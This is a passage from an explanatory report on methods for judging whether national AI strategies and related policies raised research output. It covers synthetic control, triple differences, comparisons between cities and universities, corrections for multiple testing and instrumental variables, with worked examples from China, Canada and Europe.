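Both methods assume that chance affects the treated country about as much as the others. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that this is often untrue when the units differ in size. The problem is severe here. A country that never publishes in these journals shows no variation, which makes China's rise look exceptional. A few dozen articles can greatly change a small, rich country's output per head.

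It would be fairer to compare China's percentage growth with that of the about 30 countries that published most before 2006, counting European Union members separately. For the year-by-year plot, *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) provides margins of error that remain valid with few treated units.

Cozariuc and colleagues report neither a Conley–Taber test nor a permutation test. In such a test, China would probably rank near the top for overall growth, because few countries are likely to have increased their output in leading journals as much. Its rank on the triple difference is less clear, since other countries may also have shifted towards laboratory science. Even if China ranked first, that would show only that something unusual happened there, and the plan may not have been the cause.

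### Did the plan work?

There is good evidence that China's research shifted towards the targeted fields. China's share grew by a larger factor in all four of them than in either comparison field, and the Poisson estimate is consistent with this. Relabelling is an unlikely explanation, because the study assigns articles to fields by journal, and changing a few words in an abstract would not get a chemistry paper into a leading physics journal. The result for targeted fields remains when Cozariuc and colleagues exclude articles with authors in more than one country, so international collaboration does not fully explain it.

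The government also spent heavily, and research and development spending almost doubled by 2010. One would expect a programme that trains people and builds laboratories to produce a gap that widens over many years.

It is much harder to say how much of the shift the plan caused. Chemistry and biology need equipment and large teams of students, so they may benefit more than mathematics or economics when a country expands its universities. A triple difference removes general growth only if that growth affects all fields equally. Economics may also have grown slowly for political reasons, as Cozariuc and colleagues suggest, because economists often criticise government policy.

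Funding acknowledgements also don't show whether the plan increased research output. Cozariuc and colleagues identify 29,322 articles funded by the agencies that carry out the plan. About 97 percent of these acknowledge China's National Natural Science Foundation, which the government set up in 1986, 20 years before the plan. Many of the grants might therefore have existed without it.

The evidence from timing is mixed. Physics had two of the plan's four large science programmes, but between 2000–2005 and 2006–2010 its share grew 1.9-fold, while the share of mathematics grew 2.1-fold and that of economics 2.5-fold. Physics pulled ahead only later. This could reflect the time it takes to build laboratories, or the effects of later policies, including the new funding bodies that China created after Xi Jinping became president in 2013. The estimate for 2022 includes the effects of all these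 later policies.

The plan probably contributed to the shift, but the study does not establish how much. It also covers no computer science journals, so it can't show whether the plan helps explain China's early lead in AI papers.

### Using the method for an AI strategy

A triple difference for national AI strategies would compare the growth of AI research with that of other fields in countries with a strategy, then compare that gap with the same gap in countries without one. Dozens of countries have adopted strategies, so the result would depend less on a single treated country.

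When countries adopt strategies at different times, evaluators using an ordinary difference-in-differences often pool all the countries that have not yet adopted one as a comparison group. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that pooling can bias a triple difference, because the balance between targeted and untargeted units may differ between groups of countries. They recommend estimating the effect against one group of later adopters at a time and then combining the results.

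Choosing the comparison fields is harder. Other areas of computer science, such as databases or computer networks, draw on the same students as AI and benefit from the same university expansion. But their researchers can also move into AI easily. If a strategy persuaded them to do so, it would raise the estimate twice, because AI would gain papers and the other field would lose them. A government that cut database grants to pay for its AI strategy would cause the same error.

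Geologists and historians are less likely to become AI researchers, but their fields may respond differently to university expansion or a rise in student numbers. Mathematics falls in between and might have been a good comparison for the years before AI could do much of it, but it is no longer a safe one after the surge in mathematics papers in 2026.

AI is now useful in almost every field, which makes a clean comparison difficult. If AI spread through geology at the same speed everywhere, comparing Norland's geologists with Westland's would remove the effect. But many strategies aim to spread AI at home. If Norland's strategy gives geologists computing time and training that lead to 40 extra geology papers, the triple difference falls from 200 to 160, even though the strategy has produced more research.

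Relabelling can also distort the result, for example if a paper that uses a neural network to map rock formations counts as AI instead of geology.

De Nicolò and colleagues propose a double-triple-difference model that separately estimates the effect on the targeted group and the spillover to the untargeted group. It assumes that nothing spills over into the comparison country, which is doubtful for AI strategies that recruit researchers from abroad.

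A more modest approach is to rank fields by how much they used AI before the first strategies, for example by the share of their papers from 2012 to 2016 that mention machine learning. The evaluator could then choose the fields with the lowest shares as the comparison group before looking at the results, and repeat the analysis leaving out each one in turn. Poisson regression on paper counts would avoid the problem with zeros.

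The evaluator should also report each country's total output across all fields. A triple difference measures a strategy's effect on AI output relative to other fields, and a government can raise that relative output by moving money and people from a field such as geology into AI, without increasing the country's total.

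## Building a comparison country out of several others

Whether Canada appears to have gained or lost ground in AI research depends heavily on which country it is compared with. Synthetic control replaces the single country with a weighted average of several, using a fixed rule to set the weights. Abadie (2021), one of the economists who developed the method, explains in *Using Synthetic Controls* that when a policy affects a whole state or country, a mixture of places often makes a better comparison than any one of them. He and two colleagues used the method to study a tobacco control programme that California adopted in 1988.

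### Finding the weights

Suppose an invented country, Midland, adopts an AI strategy at the end of year 3. The donor pool contains two countries, A and B, which never adopt one. The figures are AI papers per million people.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midland | 100 | 110 | 120 | 165 |
| Donor A | 80 | 90 | 100 | 130 |
| Donor B | 140 | 150 | 160 | 200 |
| Two-thirds A plus one-third B | 100 | 110 | 120 | 153.3 |

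Neither donor looks much like Midland, but two-thirds of A plus one-third of B matches it exactly in all three years before the strategy. In year 4, the same mixture gives

⅔ × 130 + ⅓ × 200 = 153.3,

which is the estimate of what Midland would have published without its strategy. Midland published 165, so the estimated effect is about 12 papers per million people. A before-and-after comparison would have credited the strategy with the whole gain of 45.

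A computer finds the weights by making the mixture's past as close as possible to the treated country's. In the simplest version, it minimises

Σ (Y₁ₜ − w₂Y₂ₜ − w₃Y₃ₜ − …)²

over the years before the strategy. Y₁ₜ is the treated country's output in year t, Y₂ₜ and Y₃ₜ are the donors' outputs, and w₂ and w₃ are their weights. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. Evaluators can also match characteristics that help to predict research output, such as national income. The sum then has a term for each characteristic, multiplied by a number that reflects its importance.

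Because the weights are limited, the mixture always lies between the lowest donor and the highest. If Midland had published 300 papers per million people in year 3, the closest possible match would have been donor B alone, at 160. This is why Abadie advises correcting for countries' size, for example by counting papers per head. The limits also usually give most donors a weight of zero, so readers can see which few countries make up the comparison and judge whether they are suitable.

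Difference-in-differences requires parallel trends, but synthetic control allows a worldwide event to affect some countries more than others. It assumes that

output without a strategy = change common to all countries + exposure × worldwide event + chance.

A country's exposure to deep learning might depend on how many of its researchers already worked on neural networks. Evaluators can't observe exposure directly, but a mixture of donor countries whose research output has risen and fallen with the treated country's for many years probably has similar exposure.

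### Deciding whether the gap is unusual

A gap of 12 papers means little if synthetic controls often miss by that much. To check whether they do, the evaluator runs a placebo test on every donor country, building a synthetic version of it from the other donors.

Some donors will show a large gap after the start date only because nothing in the pool resembled them in the first place. Evaluators therefore rank countries by

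ratio = prediction error after the start ÷ prediction error before it.

The prediction error is the square root of the average squared gap. A country whose gap is 3 papers in every year before the start and 12 in every year afterward has a ratio of 4, while a country whose gap is 12 papers throughout has a ratio of 1.

Fifteen donors plus the treated country give 16 ratios, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6.25 percent. Reaching the usual 5 percent threshold requires at least 19 donors.

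### When a perfect match is luck

Midland's synthetic control fits perfectly, but three years of data are far too few to trust that fit. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, show why with an extreme case. Adapted to research output, suppose a treated country normally publishes 110 papers per million people, the donors normally publish 100, and every country's output varies by about 10 from year to year. With only one earlier year to match, the method picks donors that happened to have a good year. The next year they fall back to 100 while the treated country stays at 110, so the evaluator reports a nonexistent effect of 10 papers per million people.

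More donors make such accidents more likely, because a computer with many series to combine can usually find a mixture that reproduces random variation. In *Synthetic Controls in Action*, Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida (2022) therefore recommend using a long run of data from before the treatment and a small pool of donors that resemble the treated country. A small pool conflicts with the placebo ranking, which needs at least 19 donors. They also recommend choosing the weights without some of the pre-treatment years, then checking how well the mixture predicts those years.

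In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) applied checks of this kind to the research output of a field rather than a country. They built a synthetic version of arXiv's mathematics section from 18 other sections, using monthly data from 2018 to 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, mathematics had 47,127 listings, 33.5 percent more than a year earlier. The synthetic version had 42,113, so the actual count was 11.9 percent higher.

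They checked this gap in three main ways:

- **Placebo ranking.** Mathematics had the highest ratio of the 15 sections that the method could match well enough, for a p-value of 1/15, or 6.7 percent.
- **Leaving out each donor in turn.** The gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.4 percent, so it does not depend on any one section.
- **Backdating.** They recalculated the weights as if the change had come in January of an earlier year. The gaps were 1.1 percent in 2023, 1.9 percent in 2024 and −6.6 percent in 2025.

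The 2026 result calls for caution because the method was off by 6.6 percent, more than half the 2026 gap, in a year without any comparable surge.

The 11.9 percent measures how much more mathematics grew than a similar mixture of other fields. It is not the effect of AI on mathematics, because researchers in the donor fields were using AI too. The same problem arises if the donor countries for a synthetic Canada have AI strategies too. If Canada's strategy raised its output by 8 percent and the donors' strategies raised theirs by 5 percent, the estimated effect would be only about 3 percent.

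### Public money for open-source software

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund pays developers to maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free. In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) estimated the fund's effect on 12 code repositories, using 62 similar unfunded repositories as donors.

The study uses a version called generalised synthetic control, which can handle several treated units with different start dates. It first finds patterns that the donors share, then uses the years before funding to estimate how strongly each funded repository followed them. Projecting those patterns forward gives the activity expected without funding. The estimate can fall outside the donors' range, so the method can match unusual cases, but it relies more on its model being right.

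| Outcome | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes accepted | +176% | 0.04 |
| New bug reports and requests | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Bug reports and requests closed | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Software releases | −48% | 0.06 |

Domenech Burin concludes that the money led existing developers to do more but did not attract new ones. A national AI strategy could have the same result if established professors wrote more papers and nobody entered the field. The conclusion that funding did not speed up work on the backlog is less convincing, because the estimate for closed reports is a rise of 127 percent, though it is too imprecise to rule out zero.

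The study is fairly good evidence that the funded projects became busier, but weak evidence of how much busier. The 12 repositories belong to only four projects. The contracts paid for work on the code, so an increase in code changes is close to a record of what the fund bought. The study also reports 54 quarters of data before funding, but its data begin in 2015 and the fund in 2022, which allows little more than 30. Domenech Burin works for the agency that runs the fund. Shortlisted projects that narrowly missed out would have made better donors, as Domenech Burin acknowledges, but they had not agreed to the use of their data.

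We can learn little from its percentages about how an AI strategy would affect a country's research. A contract worth €50,000 or more can transform a small software project, while even a large AI strategy adds only modestly to what a rich country already spends on research.

### Data protection law and AI papers in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations use personal data. *The effect of the GDPR on AI innovation* (Desmet, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, treats the EU as a single unit and compares its AI publications with those of a synthetic EU. After the law took effect, the real EU published about 1.6 fewer papers per million people than the synthetic one, or roughly 700 fewer a year.

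Desmet's study of the GDPR is the closest published use of this method to the question of AI strategies, because it estimates a government policy's effect on the number of AI papers. But it is very weak evidence that the GDPR reduced research, because the data begin in 2014 and so include only four years before the law to match. Desmet backdated the law to 2016 as a check, but this left only two years to match.

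The donor pool also has only nine countries: Australia, Canada, China, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. With nine donors, a placebo ranking cannot give a p-value below 10 percent, yet the thesis describes several of its results as highly significant. A separate regression in the thesis found no significant effect on publications.

Some of the donors are unsuitable. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and has applied the GDPR since July 2018, so it was under the same law as the EU. Canada and China launched AI strategies in 2017. If those strategies worked, they raised the output of the synthetic EU and made the real EU look worse by comparison. Desmet looked for other large policies from around 2018 and identified only Brexit, but France and Germany also adopted AI strategies that year. The estimate therefore mixes the effect of a privacy law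 with the effects of AI strategies in both the EU and the donor countries.

### Designing a synthetic Canada

Nobody appears to have published a synthetic control study of how a national AI strategy affected research publications. Liu and colleagues' study of such policies is the closest, but it uses difference-in-differences and counts patents. Canada is the natural country to start with because it acted first, when almost no other country had a strategy.

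Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) offers a convenient count for each country, but it begins in 2016. That leaves only one year before the strategy, and a perfect match on one year means nothing. With OpenAlex, the catalogue Hung used, an evaluator can start in 2000 and match 17 years, although about half of its AI papers have no institution listed.

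The counts of national AI strategies, which include Canada's, come from Dutton for 2018 and from Faveri and Bhasin for later years. The two lists use different definitions.

| Years | What the strategy could have changed in Canada | Countries with a strategy | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011 | Nothing | None | Calculate trial weights |
| 2012–2016 | Nothing | None | Test the trial weights, then recalculate them using all 17 years |
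| 2017 | Very little, since it began in March | A few, including China | Expect a gap near zero |
| 2018 | Early recruits begin to publish from Canada | 18 by December | First year with a plausible effect |
| 2019 | More recruits arrive and new students start to publish | Between 18 and 49 | Last year with a reasonable number of clean donors |
| 2020 | Students who started in 2017 or 2018 publish regularly | 49 by December | Larger effect likely, but few clean donors |
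| 2021 | The first phase is close to its full effect | Between 49 and 68 | Last year before later programmes matter much |

Countries without an AI policy, the only clean donors, run out just as the effect should become visible. By Liu and colleagues' broad definition of an AI policy, at most 17 of their 42 countries still had none at the end of 2018. Even if all 17 were good donors, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/18, or 5.6 percent.

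It would be clearer to fix two donor pools in advance than to drop each donor in the year it adopts a strategy, since dropping donors could by itself change the estimate from one year to the next. One pool would contain countries with no funded strategy by the end of 2019, with results only up to that year. The other would contain the smaller number of countries with none by the end of 2021. A third analysis could include the early adopters, as long as the evaluator presents it as a comparison between Canada's strategy and other countries' strategies.

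### Countries that no mixture can match

*An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023) ranks Canada tenth in the world for AI articles from 2013 to 2022, behind China, the United States, India, South Korea, England, Germany, Iran, Spain and Japan. A weighted average of larger and smaller producers could match Canada's total, but several of the larger ones adopted strategies early. If the pool contains only smaller countries, no weighted average of their totals can equal Canada's.

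Counting papers per head adjusts for country size but may make Canada hard to match. Canada ranked second in the world on that measure in 2024, and if it was also near the top before 2017, hardly any donor country would be above it. A better option is to take logarithms and then subtract each country's own average for 2000 to 2016, so that the method matches the pattern of growth and ignores the level.

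This adjustment would not make China a suitable case for the method. No average of smaller countries comes near its total output, and its growth has no match either. Hung found that China's share of the world's AI papers rose while the shares of the United States and the European Union each fell by more than half. For the largest producers, an evaluator would have to rely on comparisons within each country.

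Canada had supported neural network research for decades, so it may have been better placed to benefit from the rise of deep learning than any mixture of donor countries. Synthetic Canada would then grow too slowly, and the strategy would get credit for growth that came from this older advantage. Testing the trial weights on 2012 to 2016 should help to reveal this problem, because deep learning was already transforming the field by then. If the real Canada's output grew faster than the synthetic one's before 2017, a later gap would be poor evidence that the strategy worked.

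### Donors that lose researchers to Canada

Interference biases a synthetic control too, and the error depends on the weight of the donor that loses researchers. In the invented example, suppose donor A would have published 136 papers per million people in year 4, but published 130 because some of its researchers moved to Midland. Donor A has a weight of two-thirds, so its loss of 6 papers per million lowers the synthetic control by 4. The evaluator therefore reports an effect of 12 papers per million, when the true effect on Midland is about 8.

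For Canada, the evaluator should look up where the recruited chairs worked before and check whether many came from the donor countries with the largest weights. If most came from the United States, which would not be a clean donor anyway, the error would be small. If many came from one small country with a large weight, the evaluator should repeat the analysis without that country. Liu and colleagues report little migration between countries among the inventors they studied, but this is only mildly reassuring because Canada's programme was designed to make researchers move.

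### What the newer versions could add

Augmented synthetic control is useful when the best mixture of donors still doesn't fully match the treated country's past output. It uses the donors to estimate how past output predicts later output, then adjusts the result for the remaining mismatch. If synthetic Canada had been 3 percent too low before 2017, the correction would raise it afterwards by the amount a 3 percent difference usually predicts. The correction extrapolates slightly beyond the donors, so the evaluator should show the result with and without it.

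Synthetic difference-in-differences puts weights on years as well as on places. *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Child Welfare System Involvement* (2025), a study of payments to families in Flint, Michigan, uses it in this way. For Canada, the calculation would be

effect = (Canada's output after 2017 − weighted average of its earlier output) − (the same change for synthetic Canada).

Years that better predict the later period get more weight, so 2015 might count for much more than 2001. The subtraction also removes any constant difference in level between the country and its comparison. But the calculation can't replace donor countries that have adopted strategies of their own.

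Another version uses several measures of research at once. Evaluators usually calculate separate weights for each outcome, so synthetic Canada might be built mostly from Australia for papers but mostly from Norway for citations. Sun, Ben-Michael and Feller (2025), in *Using Multiple Outcomes to Improve the Synthetic Control Method*, recommend a single set of weights for all outcomes. The evaluator can choose weights that match all the outcome series together or their average.

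Matching on several outcomes at once helps because random variation in one measure is unlikely to appear in the others. Sun and colleagues show that with *K* outcomes, the upper limit on bias from matching noise falls by a factor of √*K*, so four outcomes halve it. Averaging the outcomes also lowers the limit on bias from a poor match. This works only if the same underlying forces drive all the outcomes. Papers, conference papers and doctorates in AI might meet that condition, but patents depend on companies' filing habits and probably should not be in the average.

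### Choices that can change the answer

With so many versions available, a researcher may be tempted to try them all and keep the one that best matches Canada's past. Pickett and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data, for which they knew the true effect. They modelled the data on American states before and after Alaska began paying its residents an annual dividend, and generated 1,000 datasets for each of eight scenarios.

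In a comparison of nine methods on each dataset, the method that matched the past most closely was most often the least biased of the nine, but the third most common result was that it was the most biased. It makes sense to reject a synthetic control because it matches the past poorly, but not to prefer one version over another because it matches slightly better.

A second mistake is to match only on past output and ignore other predictors. In the simulations, leaving them out sometimes helped a little, but including them often helped much more. For Canada, useful predictors might include research spending, the number of doctoral students in computer science and earlier output on neural networks, all measured before 2017.

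Technical settings can also change the results, though evaluators tend to assume they don't matter. The standard packages for two statistics programs, R and Stata, use different default rules for deciding how much each predictor counts, and Stata's rule generally performed worst in the simulations. Results even depended on which category researchers left out when a predictor consisted of shares adding up to 100 percent, such as the proportions of workers in different industries. In one scenario, this choice moved the estimates by 55 percent of the outcome's standard deviation under Stata's rule and 35 percent under R's. Pickett and colleagues prefer an augmented version of the method that does not depend on the omitted category. An evaluator of Canada's strategy should choose the donors, predictors and main method before looking at any data from after 2016, and report the alternatives beside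 the main result.

### How large an effect could the study find?

Hung's shares and Stanford HAI's world total together suggest that Canada produced very roughly 4,000 AI papers in 2020. In Nee and colleagues' study, the synthetic version of mathematics was off by up to 6.6 percent within a year. A synthetic Canada would have to predict several years ahead from fewer data points, so errors of 10 percent would not be surprising. The strategy would then need to add well over 400 papers a year for its effect to be distinguishable from error.

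That is nearly four extra papers a year for each of the 105 chairs in place by March 2021. Chairs who would otherwise have worked abroad could plausibly add that many with their students, since all their papers are new to Canada. But about half of the chairs may have been people who would have stayed in Canada anyway, and they are much less likely to have each produced four extra papers a year. If the study found no gap, it could rule out a very large effect on Canada's output, but the strategy might still have added 200 papers a year.

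## Comparing cities, regions and universities within one country

Comparing places within one country gives an evaluator more cases to work with. Few countries without an AI strategy are available to compare with Canada, but China has nearly 300 large cities, most of which never had a special AI programme. The comparison also removes the effects of anything that hits the whole country equally, such as a recession or a change in visa rules. However, it shows where research happened, and the country as a whole may have gained much less than the local differences suggest.

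Suppose Norland pays for an AI institute in the city of Harbour. If the institute hires researchers from the city of Hillside who together write 40 papers a year, and trains new researchers who together write 20, the gap between the cities widens by 100 papers a year, although Norland gains only 20.

The same comparison can miss a national gain. If Norland also bought a computer that helped each city publish 30 more papers, the difference between the cities would stay the same. The comparison would miss those 60 papers because neither city went without the computer.

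China's earlier programme of "innovative cities" may have had uneven effects of this kind. Yang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Convergence or dispersion?*, studied 275 cities from 2003 to 2020 and found that the programme raised innovation in the chosen cities but, in the short term, slowed the convergence of innovation levels across all the cities. The chosen cities may have drawn people and money from the others, or moved ahead without harming them.

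### Two Chinese programmes with similar names

China has two kinds of AI pilot zone, run by different ministries. The Ministry of Science and Technology set up "innovation and development" zones under the 2017 national AI plan to test AI technology, policy and governance. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Narrow the Urban–Rural Income Inequality?* (2026), the ministry named seven zones in 2019, six in 2020 and five in 2021. One of the 18, Deqing, is a county.

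The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the "innovation and application" zones, which are mainly meant to get industry to use AI. It approved the first in May 2019, according to *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance*. China Banking News reported that the second group consisted of Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu. All five already had a development zone, so a study of either programme can easily pick up the effects of the other.

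The development zones went to cities that were already strong in AI. Under the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone Construction Work* (2019), an applicant needed:

- universities with AI schools or research institutes, and several high-level research teams
- a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan, or about US$700 million
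- data centres and good networks
- an existing AI plan, with special funds to support it.

Each condition makes fast growth in AI research more likely even without a zone, so parallel trends between these cities and an average Chinese city are unlikely. The last condition also makes the start date unclear. If a city began funding AI in 2017 and got its zone in 2019, papers from the earlier funding could appear soon after the zone was created and be mistaken for its effect.

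The ministry considered both the strength of the cities and the spread of zones across the country's regions. Some strong cities may therefore have missed out because of their location, which helps an evaluator a little. Unsuccessful applicants would make the best comparison, if the ministry released their names. The five cities that got zones in 2021 are another option, because they met similar conditions, but they can be compared with the 2019 zones as untreated cities only until the end of 2020. That is too short a time for a new research programme to produce many papers.

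### Nine cities and an innovation index

Han, Sun and Zhong (2025), in *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance*, studied the application zones using data on 283 cities from 2012 to 2023. They measured innovation with an index based on the estimated value of each city's patents, and used difference-in-differences to compare cities with and without a zone. They counted nine cities as having a zone, so only 32 of the 3,396 yearly city records are for a city with one.

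Their estimates are all positive but vary a great deal.

| Method | Estimated effect, in standard deviations of the index |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.8 |
| With controls for income, patent applications and other factors | 2.2 |
| Only cities with similar characteristics | 1.6 |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna method | 0.75 |

One standard deviation is about 166 points on the index, and the average city scores 38. The main estimate of 2.2 standard deviations therefore implies that a zone added about 364 points, almost ten times the average city's score.

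Much of this probably reflects the size of the pilot cities. A city with a score of 1,000 that grows by 15 percent gains 150 points, while an average city growing at the same rate gains about 6. In the regression, the difference of 144 points, or almost 0.9 standard deviations, would appear as an effect of the zone. In all nine pilot cities, the index grew more slowly in 2023 than in the year before the zone started, as Han and colleagues date it. The pandemic may have slowed growth everywhere, but they give no growth rates for the comparison cities. Comparing percentage growth would be a much better test.

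Finding similar cities is difficult too. Before matching, the pilot cities had about two and a half times the income per head of the others and filed 15 times as many patent applications. Matching removed most of these differences but left only 173 yearly records. Controlling for patent applications would also remove part of a successful zone's effect, because such a zone would increase applications.

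Han and colleagues ran a placebo test by pretending that the zones began four, five or six years early. The false dates gave estimated effects of 0.75 to 0.86, at least as large as the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate for the real dates. They count this as a pass because none of these effects was statistically significant. But the test is weak evidence either way, because the margins of error were wide and the data included years when the zones really existed, so the placebo estimates could include some of the zones' real effect.

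The estimated effect was 1.7 in the cities of the Yangtze River Economic Belt and almost exactly zero elsewhere. Only three of the nine pilot cities, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Chengdu, are in the belt. Han and colleagues suggest the reason is that cities outside the belt have weaker economies and fewer resources, but the six pilot cities outside it include Beijing, Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

Eight of the nine cities also had a development zone, and the analysis does not account for this. Even if the estimate were sound, it could not show which programme was responsible. An index of all patents also cannot show whether AI research increased.

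### One policy, many outcomes

Researchers have used the two sets of zones to explain a wide range of other changes. For the development zones, *Can Artificial Intelligence Narrow the Urban–Rural Income Inequality?* reports an 8.4 percent fall in an index of inequality between city and countryside. Peng and Cai (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, report a rise of 0.038 in an index of city resilience. Luo and Wu (2026), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Policy Empower New Quality Productive Forces?*, find a rise of at least 5.8 percent in their measure of "new quality productive forces", a Chinese policy term for production driven by new technology. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* finds that share prices became less likely to crash.

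For the application zones, Wan and Li's *How do AI pilot policies affect urban carbon emissions?* reports a fall in emissions. *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation* reports that companies filed fewer low-value green patents relative to their real technical progress.

Any of these findings could be right, but testing many outcomes makes false positives more likely, as with Hung's 12 Granger tests. If there are no real effects and 20 independent outcomes are tested, the chance that at least one result passes the usual 5 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The chance is the same whether one team runs all 20 tests or 20 teams run one each.

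In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022) used real data on 293 company outcomes to measure how often testing many outcomes produces false positives. They invented state laws, assigned them random start dates, and tested whether the laws affected each outcome. On average, they got more than 20 significant results, all of them false. When they added ten real effects to the data, the tests detected those ten along with about 25 false ones.

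Heath and colleagues' solution is to demand stronger evidence as more outcomes are tested. The usual measure of that evidence is the t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. They repeatedly resampled the data to find how high the t-statistic must be to keep the chance of even one false positive at 5 percent. For policies that start at different times, this threshold rises as follows.

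| Outcomes tested so far, including the new one | t-statistic needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 2.77 |
| 20 | 2.99 |
| 114 | 3.47 |

They applied these thresholds to published studies of American state laws that made corporate takeovers harder. Of the 114 outcomes in those studies, 73 had been significant by the usual standard, but only 28 were still significant under the new thresholds.

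The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate for urban innovation has a t-statistic of about 2.6 (0.750 divided by 0.289), which would pass if innovation were the fifth outcome tested but not if it were the tenth. Heath and colleagues consider ordering outcomes by when researchers first reported them, or starting with the effects a policy was meant to have. The second ordering would set a low threshold for innovation and a higher one for the gap between urban and rural incomes. This seems sensible for the AI zones, because an effect on farmers' incomes is hard to believe until someone has shown that the zones changed AI research or its use.

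The correction accounts only for chance. Han and colleagues' main estimate has a t-statistic of 26, which would pass any of these thresholds, but it could still come from comparing very large cities with small ones.

Selective publication makes the number of tests hard to know. Researchers are less likely to write up a result that shows no effect, and journals are less likely to publish it. Suppose 100 teams each test an outcome that the zones don't affect. About five will get a result that is significant at the 5% level by chance, and if only those five publish, readers won't know about the other 95 tests. A correction for multiple testing that counts only published studies would then be too lenient.

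All the effects listed above are improvements. Selective publication would produce this pattern if researchers and journals prefer good news about the policy. But successful, fast-growing cities might also improve in many ways at once, with or without a zone.

### When one finding undermines another

Even if all these effects are real, they make it harder to use the zones to study AI itself. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether companies' use of AI makes their share prices less likely to crash, and uses the zones as a source of outside variation in AI use. This works only if the zones affect crash risk only through AI use. But Luo and Wu find that the zones also changed how cities allocated labour, capital and other resources, and helped industries upgrade. Either change could make companies more stable even if none of them used more AI.

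Each effect that researchers establish adds another route by which the policy could affect the outcome being studied. Heath and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone reusing a policy in this way explain how the new result fits with the effects already found.

The number of ways a zone could affect emissions matters much less if the question is what the zones did overall, because a fall in emissions is an effect of the policy whether it came from AI, subsidies or stricter regulation. Han and colleagues estimate the effect of having a zone but describe it as the effect of using AI, even though they say the zones also brought in skilled people and infrastructure.

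### Universities that worked on the right subjects

Comparing universities avoids part of the selection problem when a government chooses which industries to support, rather than which institutions. *The Frontiers in Manufacturing Technologies Initiative and University Innovation* (Leng and Zhang, 2024) examines a Chinese programme covering ten industries, which promoted collaboration between universities and companies but did not favour particular universities.

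One study compared the technical descriptions of the programme's ten areas with summaries of each university's research grants. It assumed that the programme would affect a university more if these texts were more similar. It then compared patent growth at universities with more and less similar texts, and found that the programme raised university patenting, mainly through work with companies.

This design is better than comparing Beijing with an average city, but the government probably chose industries whose technology was already advancing quickly. Universities working in those areas might have filed more patents anyway. The effect was also larger at universities with stronger basic research, which were perhaps best placed to benefit from that wider growth.

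*How Does University Innovation Respond to Local Industrial Development?* (2025) deals with this problem more directly. It uses the industries that Chinese provinces favoured in their five-year plans from 2006 to 2015, and covers 743 universities and 177 manufacturing industries. For example, it can compare battery patents with textile patents at a university in a province that favoured batteries, then make the same comparison in a province that did not. Like a triple difference, this removes both each university's overall growth and each industry's national growth.

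Patents in favoured industries rose by about 3 percent relative to those in other industries. The increase remained when the study accounted for each province's earlier industrial strengths and each university's earlier patents, and when it left out the leading universities, whose researchers might have helped write the plans. This is fairly good evidence that the plans influenced what universities worked on.

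It is weak evidence that universities did more research in total, because researchers who shift their work to a favoured industry raise the estimate even if their university files no more patents than before. The same problem arises when geologists switch to AI.

Companies may respond differently. Branstetter and Li examined Made in China 2025, a large industrial programme, using the accounts of listed Chinese companies. The targeted companies seemed to receive more subsidies for innovation, but showed little sign of spending more on research or filing more patents. They may have used the subsidies to replace money they would have spent anyway. Universities have less money of their own to replace because they depend heavily on public funding.

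### Defence budgets and AI patents in Europe

An instrumental variable is another possible way to deal with selection. It changes how much money a region receives but has no other connection with the region's research output. The evaluator then uses only the changes in funding that this variable causes.

Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025) used defence research budgets in this way in *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?*, which covers regions of the European Union and the United Kingdom from 2003 to 2021. Their instrument multiplies a country's spending on defence research by the share of each region's workers who had public-sector jobs in 2002. The idea is that when international tensions push up the defence budget, regions with many public employees receive more research money for reasons unrelated to their prospects in AI.

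The calculation is

effect of funding on patents = effect of the instrument on patents ÷ effect of the instrument on funding.

Evgenidis and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent rise in defence research raises a region's public research spending by 0.43 percent. Their final result implies that the same rise increases AI patents per person by about 0.116 percent. Dividing 0.116 by 0.43 gives 0.27, so 10 percent more public research spending would produce 2.7 percent more AI patents per person. An ordinary regression gives an increase of only 0.5 percent for the same extra spending.

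The instrument is not very credible, because defence research can lead to AI patents without passing through a region's public research budget. A defence ministry might pay a company to develop image recognition for drones, and the company might patent it. Evgenidis and colleagues note that companies in France and the United Kingdom often carry out publicly funded research under defence contracts, and they recommend defence research as a source of civilian AI innovation. If half of the 0.116 percent came directly from such contracts, the true effect of public research spending would be 0.135, half their estimate.

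They attribute the gap between the two methods to errors in the spending data, which would make the ordinary estimate too small. That is plausible, because they had to fill in up to a third of the values for some regions. But the gap could also come from a direct effect of defence contracts, which would make the instrumental estimate too large.

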